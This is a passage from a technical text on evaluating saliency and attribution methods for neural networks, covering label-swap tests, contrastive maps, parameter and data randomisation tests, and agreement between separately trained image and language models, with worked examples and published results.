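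Deng and colleagues also measured the average distance between the maps for two randomly chosen classes on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The distance was much larger for the gradient, SmoothGrad and LRP with the epsilon rule than for guided backpropagation.

Deep Taylor decomposition also had a fairly large average distance, because on some photographs one class had a negative logit and its map was zero everywhere. On other photographs, the two maps were almost identical. The average therefore partly measured how often a logit was negative. A tester should count empty maps separately and scale the others to the same length, so that the distance doesn't depend on how large a method's scores are.

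### Choosing the second label

A random second label is the easiest to use, and it exposes methods whose maps don't depend on the label at all. A method that fails this test has a serious problem unless the model uses the same features for both classes. Passing is weak evidence, though, because nobody knows what the "teapot" map for a picture of a dog should look like, so any difference between the two maps counts as success, even if it is noise.

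The class with the second-highest score is more relevant to someone who wants to know why the model chose one class over another. But this class is often similar to the predicted one, so the two may share most of their evidence. That makes a high similarity score between their maps hard to interpret.

The clearest second label to test is another object in the same picture. If the picture shows a dog and a cat, the maps for "dog" and "cat" should mostly highlight different places. A tester can confirm this by masking each animal in turn. This check is necessary because a network might use something else in the picture, such as a sofa, as evidence for the cat.

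Pictures of a single object can hide a method's failure to use the label. If a photograph shows only a dog, a method that outlines whatever is in the foreground will produce a convincing "dog" map without using the label. Even an edge detector could do this. If there were also a cat in the photograph, the same method would highlight both animals for both labels, making the failure obvious.

### Overlap between the two most likely classes

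Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, ran the runner-up version of the test on photographs from ImageNet and CIFAR-100, which have one label each. For each model and dataset, they drew 1,000 images and kept those that the network classified correctly. They then computed maps for the two most likely classes and measured the share of the top 5% of pixels that the maps had in common.

A method passed if its median agreement was significantly below 50% in a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test (p < 0.05).

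All the methods were relatives of Grad-CAM, which combine a layer's feature maps using different weights. CASE is the paper's own method. The table gives the p-values on ImageNet, with passes in bold:

| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.87 | **< 0.0001** | 1 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | **0.018** | **< 0.0001** | 1 | **< 0.0001** |
| Ablation-CAM | 1 | **< 0.0001** | 1 | 1 |
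| LayerCAM | **< 0.0001** | **< 0.0001** | 1 | 1 |
| Score-CAM | **< 0.0001** | **< 0.0001** | **< 0.0001** | 1 |
| CASE | **< 0.0001** | **< 0.0001** | **< 0.0001** | **< 0.0001** |

The 50% threshold is lenient. Two random selections of 5% of the pixels would share about 5% of their selected pixels, so a method with a median agreement of 45% could pass with nine times the overlap expected by chance. A very small p-value is strong evidence that the median is below 50%, but it doesn't show how far below, so testers should also report the median.

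The top 5% of the map also covers an area of only about two and a half cells, because ResNet-50's last feature maps have 7 by 7 cells for a standard image. The score therefore mainly measures whether the two maps peak in the same place.

Score-CAM passed on ResNet, but Williamson and colleagues describe its maps for the two classes in their ResNet examples as visually indistinct and sometimes absent. Empty maps may explain part of this discrepancy. If every pixel scores zero, the "top 5%" depends on how the program breaks ties, so its overlap with another map is meaningless.

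The result also depends on the layer. All six methods passed on DenseNet-201 with its last convolutional layer, and again on CIFAR-100 after training with five different random seeds. But when Williamson and colleagues switched to the normalisation layer just before the classifier, only CASE and Score-CAM passed. They attribute the better result with the convolutional layer to sparse, selective features, because fewer than 20 of its channels were active per class, compared with several hundred in the other networks. However, that layer has only 32 channels in total, and DenseNet joins them to the outputs of earlier layers, so the classifier receives 1,920. Maps of those 32 channels leave out most of what the classifier uses, and their low overlap may not hold for all 1,920.

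Grad-CAM's results on ResNet and VGG look bad, but they don't prove that it ignores the label. The test used photographs with one label each and did not check whether the networks used different pixels for the two classes. To find out whether the method or the network is responsible for these results, a tester needs images where the evidence for each class is in a known place.

### Putting several classes in one image

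Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, built such images by joining four photographs into a two-by-two grid. They used photographs that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence. In the grid pointing game, an existing test that they adopted, each photograph shows a different class. The tester explains one of these classes and measures the share of positive attribution inside its cell:

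$$L_i = \frac{\sum_{p \in \text{cell } i} A^+(p)}{\sum_{p} A^+(p)}$$

Here $A^+(p)$ is the positive attribution of pixel $p$. A perfect score is 1, and spreading the attribution evenly gives 0.25.

If a method ignores the label, it produces the same map for all four classes. The shares in the four cells add up to 1, so the method's average score over the four classes is exactly 0.25, however well the map outlines the objects. An average clearly above 0.25 shows that the map depends on the label.

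Rao and colleagues computed 2,000 maps per method on VGG19 and ResNet-152. When they traced attributions back to the pixels, the gradient, guided backpropagation, gradient times input and integrated gradients did little better than spreading attribution evenly. Grad-CAM did well at the last convolutional layer, where it is usually applied. It can therefore separate classes that are in different places, which suggests that its high overlap in the runner-up test came at least partly from shared evidence or the choice of images.

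The comparison was unfair to the pixel-level methods, because Grad-CAM explains only the last part of the network. When Rao and colleagues applied every method to the last convolutional layer, integrated gradients and gradient times input did about as well as Grad-CAM. Blurring the pixel-level maps also helped. On VGG19, integrated gradients with a wide blur did better than Grad-CAM at the last layer. So the original maps did contain information about the label, but pixel-scale noise hid it.

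LRP scored well at every layer when it used the epsilon rule in the fully connected layers and passed relevance only through positive contributions in most of the convolutional layers. Its results depended strongly on the choice of rules, so these good scores don't contradict the poor result for deep Taylor decomposition on the dog and cat.

A score below 1 doesn't always mean the map is wrong. In one grid with two breeds of dog, covering the second dog changed the logit for the first dog's breed. The network was using both dogs for that logit, so a correct map would highlight both.

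Rao and colleagues removed this ambiguity with a test called DiFull. They passed the four photographs through the convolutional layers separately and gave each its own classifier, so that a photograph in one cell could not affect the output for another. They also put photographs of the same class in the top-left and bottom-right cells. If the tester explains the top-left output, any attribution in the bottom-right cell must be wrong.

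Gradient-based methods were almost perfect on this test, because the gradient for a disconnected cell is zero. Grad-CAM, however, highlighted both photographs of the repeated class. Suppose a feature map has the value 1 in the two cells with those photographs, top-left and bottom-right, and 0 in the other two, and the gradient is 1 in the top-left cell and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM averages the gradient to get a weight of 1/4 and multiplies the whole feature map by it, so both cells score 1/4. Multiplying the gradient by the feature map cell by cell would give 1 in the top-left cell and 0 in the bottom-right one. Grad-CAM therefore found the right class but did not show which copy the model had used, an error that a label swap alone would not reveal.

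### Comparing an object classifier with a scene classifier

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, used a different method to create images in which the evidence for each label was known. They pasted objects from ten classes, such as dogs and backpacks, into scenes from ten classes, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Each of the 100,000 images had an object label and a scene label, and they trained one network on the object labels and another on the scene labels.

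They then confirmed which part of the image each network used. Without the objects, the object network's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 9.7%, about the level of guessing, while the scene network's rose slightly, from 94.0% to 95.5%. With the scenes greyed out, the scene network's accuracy fell to 9.8% and the object network's rose to 93.1%.

The model contrast score is the average attribution inside the object's area for the object network minus the same average for the scene network:

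$$\text{MCS} = G_{\text{object}}(f_{\text{object}}) - G_{\text{object}}(f_{\text{scene}})$$

Yang and Kim scaled each map to lie between 0 and 1 and kept only positive values. A good method should score high, because the object matters far more to the first network. A method that always highlights the object scores zero.

Grad-CAM scored highest of the methods that produce maps, followed by SmoothGrad. The plain gradient scored low, a weakness that the input tests alone would not have revealed, since it was one of the two best methods on Yang and Kim's tests of input changes.

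The score doesn't measure label sensitivity alone, because the two networks have different weights as well as different labels. A low score shows that the map fails to reflect the combined change, but a high score doesn't show whether the map responded to the weights or the labels. A single network with outputs for both objects and scenes would allow a separate test of the label, since the tester could switch from "dog" to "bedroom" without changing the weights.

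In a second experiment, Yang and Kim kept the type of label fixed and trained ten scene networks on data with a dog pasted into anywhere from one to all ten of the scene classes. When only bamboo forests contained the dog, removing it reduced accuracy on that class from 97% to 78%. When all ten classes contained it, removing it hardly affected accuracy. Grad-CAM's attribution to the dog closely followed the dog's declining effect on accuracy, while guided backpropagation changed very little and kept showing the dog's edges. This experiment measures model sensitivity, because the networks differ mainly in what they have learned.

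### Adding the same function to every logit

Even a correct map of a logit can give a misleading result in a label test. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged:

$$\frac{e^{f_c(x) + g(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x) + g(x)}} = \frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

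The factor $e^{g(x)}$ appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. But the gradient of each logit changes by the gradient of $g$.

In the linear example, let $g(x) = 10x_1 + 10x_2$, which adds (10, 10) to both classes' weights:

| | Original | After the addition |
|---|---|---|
| Logits at (2, 1) | 5 and 4 | 35 and 34 |
| Probability of A | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Gradient for A | (3, −1) | (13, 9) |
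| Gradient for B | (1, 2) | (11, 12) |
| Gradient for A minus gradient for B | (2, −3) | (2, −3) |

The model still makes the same predictions with the same confidence for every input, but the cosine similarity between the two gradient maps rises from 0.14 to 0.98, where 1 means that the maps point in the same direction. A tester would conclude that the gradient had become less sensitive to the label, although neither the method nor any prediction had changed. A different $g$ could instead make the maps less alike.

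The same thing happens with gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and SHAP, because each adds its own map of $g$ to the map of every class. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that a logit is meaningless on its own, and recommend that removal tests measure probabilities or accuracy instead of logits.

"Meaningless" is too strong if someone wants to explain the logit itself, since the maps correctly show how the logit changes. But most users want to know why the model chose one class over another, and a logit's map mixes the reasons for that choice with whatever raises all the logits together.

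Srinivas and Fleuret ask why gradient maps usually look sensible in ordinarily trained networks, where no arbitrary function has been added. They suggest that the logits also act as a rough model of what images of each class look like. In their experiments, training a network to improve this hidden model made its gradient maps clearer, and making the hidden model worse made the maps less clear. A map could therefore highlight a dog partly because the picture looks like a normal photograph, which tells the user little about why the network chose one breed over another.

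### Explaining one label rather than another

The difference map, or contrastive map, used earlier to answer "Why A and not B?" avoids this problem. It explains $f_A - f_B$, so anything that adds equally to both logits cancels out. In the table above, the contrastive gradient is (2, −3) before and after the addition, and the contrastive gradient times input stays at (4, −3). The gradient-times-input values match the model's behaviour. For example, removing the first feature turns A's lead of 1 into a deficit of 3, a drop of 4.

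Contrastive maps also help with related classes. If C's weights are (3, −1.1), the map for "Why A rather than C?" is (0, 0.1). The first feature dominates the separate maps for A and C but does not affect the choice between them.

For the gradient, integrated gradients and SHAP, subtracting the two maps gives the same result as explaining the difference directly. This isn't true for methods that discard negative values. Suppose that before its final ReLU, Grad-CAM gives two places the values (−2, 3) for A and (−5, 1) for B. Subtracting the finished maps gives (0, 3) − (0, 1) = (0, 2). Explaining the difference gives the correct contrast, (3, 2), because the first place counts less against A than against B.

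To test a contrastive map of label A against label B, a tester should keep A and change the alternative, for example from B to C, and then check each map against how much removing features changes A's lead over the corresponding alternative. Swapping A and B doesn't work as a test. If the method is linear, the swap only reverses the signs, so the absolute maps are identical whatever the model does.

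Explaining the logarithm of a probability also removes the shared part, because its gradient is an average of contrasts:

$$\nabla \log p_A = \sum_c p_c \, (\nabla f_A - \nabla f_c)$$

Each alternative counts in proportion to its probability. In the example, B has a probability of 0.27, so the map is 0.27 × (2, −3), or about (0.54, −0.81). The scores shrink towards zero as the model becomes certain of A, and with many classes the user can't see which alternative a feature is evidence against. Yang and colleagues name this choice of output and the use of absolute values as the two common factors that distort comparisons between methods.

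CASE, the method that passed on all four networks, is a contrastive version of Grad-CAM. It takes the gradient $u$ of the target class with respect to the feature maps and the average gradient $v$ of the three classes that the network most often confuses with it. It then removes the part of the first gradient that points in the same direction as the second:

$$u - \frac{u \cdot v}{v \cdot v} \, v$$

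CASE's low overlap is partly a result of its design. The runner-up is often one of the classes that the network confuses with the target, and CASE removes what such classes share before the test measures overlap. Williamson and colleagues therefore also masked the top 5% of pixels and measured the drop in the predicted class's probability. On ResNet, the average drop was 0.141 for CASE and 0.136 for Grad-CAM, which was not a significant difference. On VGG, it was 0.132 for CASE and significantly larger for LayerCAM (0.154) and Score-CAM (0.147). The paper's text says that Grad-CAM++ also beat CASE on VGG, but its figures show a smaller drop for Grad-CAM++, 0.102.

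This trade-off makes sense because masking a dog's whole head may lower the probability of "husky" more than masking the few markings that distinguish a husky from a malamute, even though the markings better answer the question "Why husky rather than malamute?" A fairer test would measure how much masking changes the difference between the husky and malamute scores, which Williamson and colleagues did not do.

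CASE doesn't fully solve the problem of shared logits either. In the linear example, with B as the only alternative, its formula gives (2.8, −1.4) for the original weights and about (2.6, −2.4) after adding (10, 10) to both classes. Simple subtraction gives (2, −3) both times.

The same reasoning applies to language models. A language model chooses the next token, which is a word or part of a word, by computing a logit for every token in its vocabulary and applying a softmax. Adding the same function to all the logits would change every token's map without changing the text the model writes.

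Suppose a model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", and that the two nouns contribute to the logits as follows:

| Word in the text | Contribution to "are" | Contribution to "is" | "are" rather than "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| keys | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| cabinet | 3 | 4 | −1 |

The ordinary map for "are" gives both nouns large positive scores, because both make some verb likely. The contrastive map shows that "keys" favours the plural and "cabinet" counts against it. A user needs this information to check whether the model has matched the verb to the right noun.

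A tester should choose the alternative token to fit the question instead of automatically taking the second most likely token. That token might be "were", in which case the contrast would explain the choice of tense. It might also be the same word with different spacing, and the map would then be about formatting.

### Shuffling the training labels

The label swaps above all change the target label, which the tester chooses after training. In their data randomisation test, Adebayo and colleagues changed the training labels instead. They shuffled the labels of MNIST and of Fashion MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing pictures, and trained networks on the shuffled data. They then compared the maps from these networks with the maps from networks trained on the true labels, using the same test images.

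They trained the second network until its accuracy on the shuffled training data exceeded 95%. It can reach this level only by memorising the examples, because the shuffled labels are unrelated to the images. Its accuracy on new images is no better than chance. Without the 95% requirement, the second network might have learned almost nothing, and the test would resemble a comparison with an untrained network.

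A method should give different maps for the two networks if it reflects what they learned about the relationship between images and labels. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of assigning random diagnoses to CT scans. If the maps stayed the same, they could not have explained how the scans relate to the correct diagnoses. The results on the digits were mixed:

| Method | Effect of shuffling the training labels |
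|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | Maps changed substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Maps changed and became more disconnected |
| Guided backpropagation | Maps changed visibly, but most of the digit still had positive scores |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Many signs changed, but the digit's shape remained visible |

The last row is partly due to the data. The background pixels of an MNIST image are zero, so with a zero baseline both methods score them zero, whatever the network has learned. The digit therefore stands out in both maps, and someone who looked only at its shape could mistake the map from the network trained on shuffled labels for a sensible explanation.

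This test, which Boggust and colleagues list under label sensitivity, is also a test of model sensitivity, because the tester explains the same target label for two networks with different weights. A method can therefore pass it while ignoring the target label. For example, the earlier toy map that multiplies the input by the summed absolute weights of both classes would change when training produced different weights, even though it is identical for A and B.

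A tester who runs it should use the same target label for both networks, because they will often predict different classes for the same image. If the tester explains each network's own prediction, the target label changes along with the weights, and the tester can't tell which change affected the map. It also helps to compare two networks trained on the true labels from different random starting weights. Their maps will differ somewhat too, so only a larger difference can be attributed to the shuffled labels.

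## Testing whether the map depends on the model's parameters

The data randomisation test requires training a second network on shuffled labels. The parameter randomisation test, which Adebayo and colleagues introduced in the same 2018 paper, takes less computation. It tests model sensitivity by overwriting some of a trained network's weights with random numbers. The altered network has lost part of what it learned, so a map that reflects this learning should change.

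### The procedure

1. Choose a set of inputs and a target label for each, and save the trained model's maps.
2. Replace the weights of one layer, or one block of layers, with random values.
3. Recompute the maps for the same inputs and target labels, with identical settings.
4. Compare the old and new maps with a similarity score, and record how much the model's outputs changed.
5. Move to the next layer and repeat.

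Cascading randomisation starts at the output layer and moves back towards the input. Each randomised layer stays random, so by the end the network has no learned weights left. Independent randomisation changes one layer at a time and keeps the trained weights everywhere else, so each step needs a fresh copy of the trained model. *AgroXAI*, which describes a system for diagnosing plant diseases, uses this approach, reloading the model before randomising its classification head, its last stage or its last two stages.

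As in the data randomisation test, the target label has to stay fixed. Otherwise, a method that responded only to the label could pass.

Adebayo and colleagues drew the random weights from a normal distribution with its tails cut off, and got the same results with a uniform distribution. In their main network, they also reset the biases and the values in the normalisation layers. Some testers shuffle a layer's existing weights instead, which keeps their average size the same.

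A change of sign can make a map look more sensitive than it is. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, found that randomising the last layer sometimes reversed every sign in the maps from deep Taylor decomposition and from LRP with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$. They therefore compared the original map with both the new map and its inverse, and kept the higher similarity score.

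Recording the model's outputs helps to interpret a map that stays the same after randomisation. *Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle* describes a test of LeGrad, an attribution method for transformer networks. Randomising only the last block changed the predicted class for between a third and two thirds of the images, but the new maps still correlated above 0.93 with the originals. The maps no longer resembled the originals under the full cascade.

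*Signal or noise?* compared attribution methods on a network that detects atrial fibrillation in heart recordings. The correlations fell within the first three steps, along with the network's accuracy. Most ended near zero, but those for the gradient, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation fell more slowly and stayed above zero even when the whole network was random.

### The original results

Adebayo and colleagues mainly tested Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, and randomised its parameters in 17 steps. They also tested smaller networks on MNIST and Fashion MNIST, including a convolutional network with 99.2% accuracy on the MNIST digits and a fully connected one with 98.7%. They used rank correlation for all the networks, but SSIM and HOG only for the ImageNet maps, because these two scores suit natural images better.

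The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed as the cascade moved down the network, while the guided backpropagation maps hardly did. For integrated gradients, the signed correlation fell to zero almost at once, but the absolute correlation stayed high.

This split arises because integrated gradients multiplies the gradients by the input. Suppose an input is (8, 4, 2, 0), and the gradients are (1, 1, −1, −1) before randomisation and (−1, 1, 1, −1) after it. The products are (8, 4, −2, 0) and (−8, 4, 2, 0). Their signed rank correlation is −0.4, but their absolute values are identical. Real gradients also change in size, so the absolute correlation would usually be below 1, but bright pixels still tend to score high and black ones always score zero. For a linear model with random weights, integrated gradients with a black baseline produces a noisy copy of the input image.

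Whether integrated gradients passes the test therefore depends on how people use its maps. The signs of the scores carry information about the model, but many heatmaps show only the size of the scores. The outline of a bird in such a heatmap is not evidence that the network has learned to recognise birds.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that the choice of tasks confounds these experiments, an objection that the next section takes up.

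### Edge detectors and untrained networks

An edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model, would get a perfect similarity score at every step of a parameter randomisation test. Adebayo and colleagues found that its output looks strikingly like the maps from some attribution methods. When they erased everything except the edges from a photograph, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM produced maps that looked much the same as before.

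A very simple network shows how edges can appear in a map without any learning. It slides one 3 by 3 filter $w$ over an image, applies a ReLU at every position, and adds up the results. The gradient for one pixel is:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{i,j}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1} \sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\, w_{k,l}$$

Here $a$ is 1 at positions where the ReLU is active and 0 elsewhere. In a uniform area, the nine values of $a$ around a pixel are all the same, so every pixel gets the same gradient, which is either the sum of the filter's weights or zero. Near an edge, some positions are active and others are not, so the gradient differs from that of the surrounding pixels.

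The same thing happens in one dimension. Take a row of pixels that jumps from 1 to 5, and a filter that computes twice the left neighbour minus the right neighbour. Its output is positive in the even areas, but it is 2 − 5 = −3 at the two pixels on either side of the jump, where the ReLU switches off. A second filter computes three times the pixel minus both neighbours, and switches off only at the last dark pixel. Near the jump, the gradients are:

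| | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Gradient with the left-minus-right filter | 1 | −1 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Gradient with the centre-minus-neighbours filter | 1 | 2 | −2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Both maps mark the edge, although neither filter was trained. Some filters would miss it. For example, if the first filter computed twice the right neighbour minus the left, the ReLU would stay active everywhere and the gradient would be 1 throughout. But a real layer has many filters, so some will usually respond to any given edge. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar happens in networks with many layers, but they derive it only for a single layer.

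Earlier researchers used untrained convolutional networks with random parameters to remove noise from images and fill in missing parts, so an architecture can be useful without training. A map that stays the same when a network's parameters are randomised may therefore still contain information about its architecture. Adebayo and colleagues accept such a map for tasks where knowing the architecture is enough, but it can't help anyone find out what a particular network learned.

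### A bug in the guided backpropagation results

When Sixt and colleagues repeated the test, their guided backpropagation maps differed from the published ones. They confirmed a bug in Adebayo and colleagues' code, which had kept the guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps identical even when the cascade reached the layers near the input.

The central finding still holds. On VGG-16, Sixt and colleagues still got the same guided backpropagation map after randomising the last layer, which makes the final choice between classes. Most of the other modified backpropagation methods they tested were similarly insensitive to later layers, for reasons a later section explains. But the stronger impression that guided backpropagation maps are independent of the whole network no longer holds. The bug may also have affected a widely noticed picture in the original paper, in which the maps of a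 child's bone X-ray look the same for a trained network and a completely random one.

A medical study also supports this narrower finding, though not independently, because Adebayo helped develop its randomisation code. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, ran the cascade on networks that detect a collapsed lung or pneumonia in chest X-rays. A method passed if the SSIM between its original and new maps fell below the average for 50 pairs of maps of different X-rays. Guided backpropagation stayed above this threshold until the cascade reached the lowest layer. It then passed only narrowly on the collapsed-lung data, with an SSIM of 0.355 against a threshold of 0.359.

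### Reading a recent test layer by layer

The order of randomisation can change the conclusion. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (Meijer and Bos, 2025) adapts RISE to explain why a network treats two inputs as similar or different. The method randomly masks an image 1,000 times and measures how far the network's output for each masked version is from its output for a second image. It then compares the 10% of masks that gave the largest distances with the 10% that gave the smallest.

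To test the method, they shuffled the weights of VGG16's 16 layers and explained the distance between a picture of a bee and one of a fly. These are some of the rank correlations with the original map:

| Layer | Cascade from the output | Cascade from the input | One layer at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.02 | −0.18 | 0.92 |
| 7 | −0.09 | 0.01 | 0.67 |
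| 9 | −0.11 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| 15 | −0.27 | −0.01 | 0.54 |
| 16 | −0.22 | 0.02 | 0.18 |

In the two cascades, all 32 correlations lie between −0.27 and 0.30. The negative ones don't mean much, because the masks have a resolution of only 8 by 8. A map therefore contains about 64 independent values, and the correlation between two unrelated maps of that size would typically be about 0.13 away from zero. These low correlations show that the original map lost most or all of its structure at the first step of each cascade. The later steps add little evidence, because the layers randomized at the first step stayed random.

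The last column is less favourable, with correlations from 0.32 to 0.92 for layers 4 to 15. Meijer and Bos correctly write that all three modes give low correlations after randomising the first layer, but their statement leaves out these twelve layers.

A correlation of 0.92 could mean that the method is insensitive to a change in the model, or that shuffling layer 4 barely changed how the model responds. The second explanation is more likely here, because the method uses only the model's outputs. Its map will stay nearly the same if roughly the same masks still produce the largest and smallest distances. Measuring how the distances changed would show which explanation is correct. This reasoning doesn't apply to guided backpropagation, whose map can stay the same while the outputs change.

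These numbers come from a single pair of images, and random masks add some variation. A tester should also compare two maps made from the unaltered model with different masks. The correlation between those two maps is the highest score one can reasonably expect if the randomised runs also use new masks.

### When the map should stay the same

A method that returned new random numbers every time would pass the parameter randomisation test, with a correlation near zero at every step. Testing model sensitivity therefore also requires checking that the map stays the same when the model is effectively unchanged.

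The strictest version of this requirement is implementation invariance, the axiom that two networks must receive identical attributions if their outputs match on every input. For example, doubling a hidden ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights changes the network's parameters but not its outputs.

Sundararajan and colleagues give an example of two equivalent networks with different structures:

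$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

$$g(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

The expressions inside the outer ReLU differ only when $x_1$ is below 1. Neither is positive in that case, so both networks output 0. At the input (3, 1), both output 1, and the maps are:

| Method | Map for $f$ | Map for $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
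| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| LRP, biases left out of the division | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| LRP, biases included | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |

Sundararajan and colleagues conclude that LRP violates the axiom, as does DeepLIFT, a method that passes differences from a baseline back through the network. For LRP, whether the example shows a violation depends on how the rule treats biases. If the rule leaves them out, the two maps differ because the subtraction of 1 happens at a different place in each network. If it includes them, as the epsilon rule given earlier does, LRP equals gradient times input on these networks and gives the same map for both.

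Separately trained networks almost never compute exactly the same function, so the axiom rarely applies to them. Researchers have therefore tried looser tests that compare networks with similar accuracy or outputs.

### Agreement between separately trained networks

Arun and colleagues trained two Inception v3 networks separately on the same chest X-rays and defined repeatability as the similarity between the two networks' maps. They defined reproducibility as the similarity between maps from Inception v3 and DenseNet-121, which has a different architecture. All the networks performed about equally well. On the collapsed-lung data, for example, the two Inception networks had AUROCs of 0.889 and 0.907, and the DenseNet had 0.909.

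The highest scores in both tests came from XRAI, a method that builds on integrated gradients but scores whole regions of an image. Arun and colleagues suggest that combining small regions into larger ones evens out differences between networks. But XRAI was also one of only two methods that failed the randomisation test on both datasets. Putting the SSIM values from the different tests side by side shows why agreement between networks can be misleading:

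| Maps compared | XRAI, collapsed lung | XRAI, pneumonia | SmoothGrad, collapsed lung | SmoothGrad, pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same X-ray, two trained networks | 0.643 | 0.836 | 0.176 | 0.270 |
| Same X-ray, trained and random networks | 0.814 | 0.723 | 0.565 | 0.253 |
| Different X-rays, one trained network | 0.631 | 0.646 | 0.314 | 0.315 |

On the collapsed-lung data, a trained network's XRAI maps resembled those of a random network more than those of another trained network. XRAI maps were also only slightly more alike for the same X-ray than for different ones. XRAI still passed the repeatability test on this dataset, because Arun and colleagues required an SSIM above 0.5, and even maps of different patients exceeded that. The average SSIM between maps of different X-rays is a better threshold than a fixed number, because it varies so much between methods.

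Arun and colleagues also compared the maps with the outputs of networks trained to mark the diseased area. The outputs of two such networks for collapsed lungs had an SSIM of 0.976 with each other, far higher than for any attribution method. This comparison is demanding because both networks had learned to reproduce the same human-drawn outlines, whereas the classifiers had learned only to give the right diagnosis and could use different parts of the image to do so.

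In *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand measured how much maps vary when only the randomness of training changes. They trained 30 copies of ResNet-18 on the same photographs from ten ImageNet classes, varying only the starting weights and the random order of examples. All the copies reached between 87.4% and 89.1% accuracy.

For each image, they computed the average map $\mu$ over the 30 networks and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of each pixel's score, and compared their sizes:

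$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\|\mu\|_2}{\|\sigma\|_2}$$

The signal-to-noise ratio for the gradient was 0.59, so the variation between the networks' maps was about 70% larger than the signal they shared. If the variation is independent from one network to the next, the cosine similarity between two networks' maps is about $\text{SNR}^2 / (1 + \text{SNR}^2)$, which is 0.26 here. For some images, the difference was obvious. In a photograph of a golf ball, one network's map highlighted an area that hardly overlapped with the area highlighted in the average map.

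The other methods' ratios for these networks were:

| Method | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.39 |
| Gradient | 0.59 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.65 |
| SmoothGrad applied to integrated gradients | 0.68 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.70 |
| LIME | 1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 2.36 |

Grad-CAM's lead may be inflated because its maps normally contain only positive values, which can't cancel out when the maps are averaged. Even maps of independent random numbers between 0 and 1 would have a ratio of 1.73, because each pixel would average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.29. Each map's mean should be subtracted before signed and positive maps are compared.

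Much of the variation comes from the order of the training examples and other random choices during training. When Woerl and colleagues gave all the networks the same starting weights, the gradient's ratio rose only from 0.69 to 0.83. In tests on small networks, wider layers raised the ratio, while adding layers or ReLUs lowered it. These results fit the idea that networks with more ways to solve a task reach different solutions, though Woerl and colleagues could not rule out that depth and nonlinearity amplify small numerical differences.

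A proposed remedy is to average the maps from many networks. With 30 networks, this raises the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of about 5.5, the square root of 30. An average map can help a researcher learn which features of a tissue sample predict a disease, but it doesn't help check the one network a hospital has installed, because that network may rely on something the others don't.

### Model consistency for language models

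Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, used distillation to try to make two models more alike than separately trained models are. Distillation trains a smaller "student" model to imitate the outputs of a larger one. If the two models make decisions in the same way, their maps should agree. Ding and Koehn call this agreement model consistency and measure it with the Pearson correlation between the two models' scores for the words in a text.

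They tested three kinds of language model. LSTMs and QRNNs read a text in order and carry information forward in a memory, while Transformers can connect any two words directly. To keep each map focused on one decision, they replaced the last layer with one that predicts only whether the next word should be singular or plural, or masculine or feminine. The ranges below cover their four datasets:

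| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.08 to 0.37 | 0.07 to 0.45 | 0.25 to 0.55 |
| QRNN | 0.15 to 0.23 | 0.01 to 0.14 | 0.26 to 0.39 |
| Transformer | 0.10 to 0.29 | 0.57 to 0.69 | 0.22 to 0.45 |

SmoothGrad was the most consistent method for the Transformer and the least consistent for the QRNN, so a tester can't assume that a consistency score from one kind of model applies to another. The size of the student doesn't explain the pattern, since the Transformer's student was reduced the most. It had only 4 of the 16 layers and 61% fewer parameters, while the other students had lost one layer and less than 20% of their parameters.

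Low consistency doesn't show which of the two maps is wrong. In a separate test, Ding and Koehn checked whether the maps gave more importance to a noun whose number (singular or plural) matched the prediction than to one whose number didn't. On one dataset, integrated gradients did so in 80% of cases for the QRNN and 98% for its student. The student's maps were different but made more grammatical sense, perhaps because the student had learned a simpler way to make the prediction.

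*Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for language models, still lists model consistency as a test of faithfulness and treats a higher score as better. On its own, the score has the same weakness as repeatability, because a method that always gave the most importance to the last noun in the text would be perfectly consistent between any two models.

### Whether equally accurate models should have equal maps

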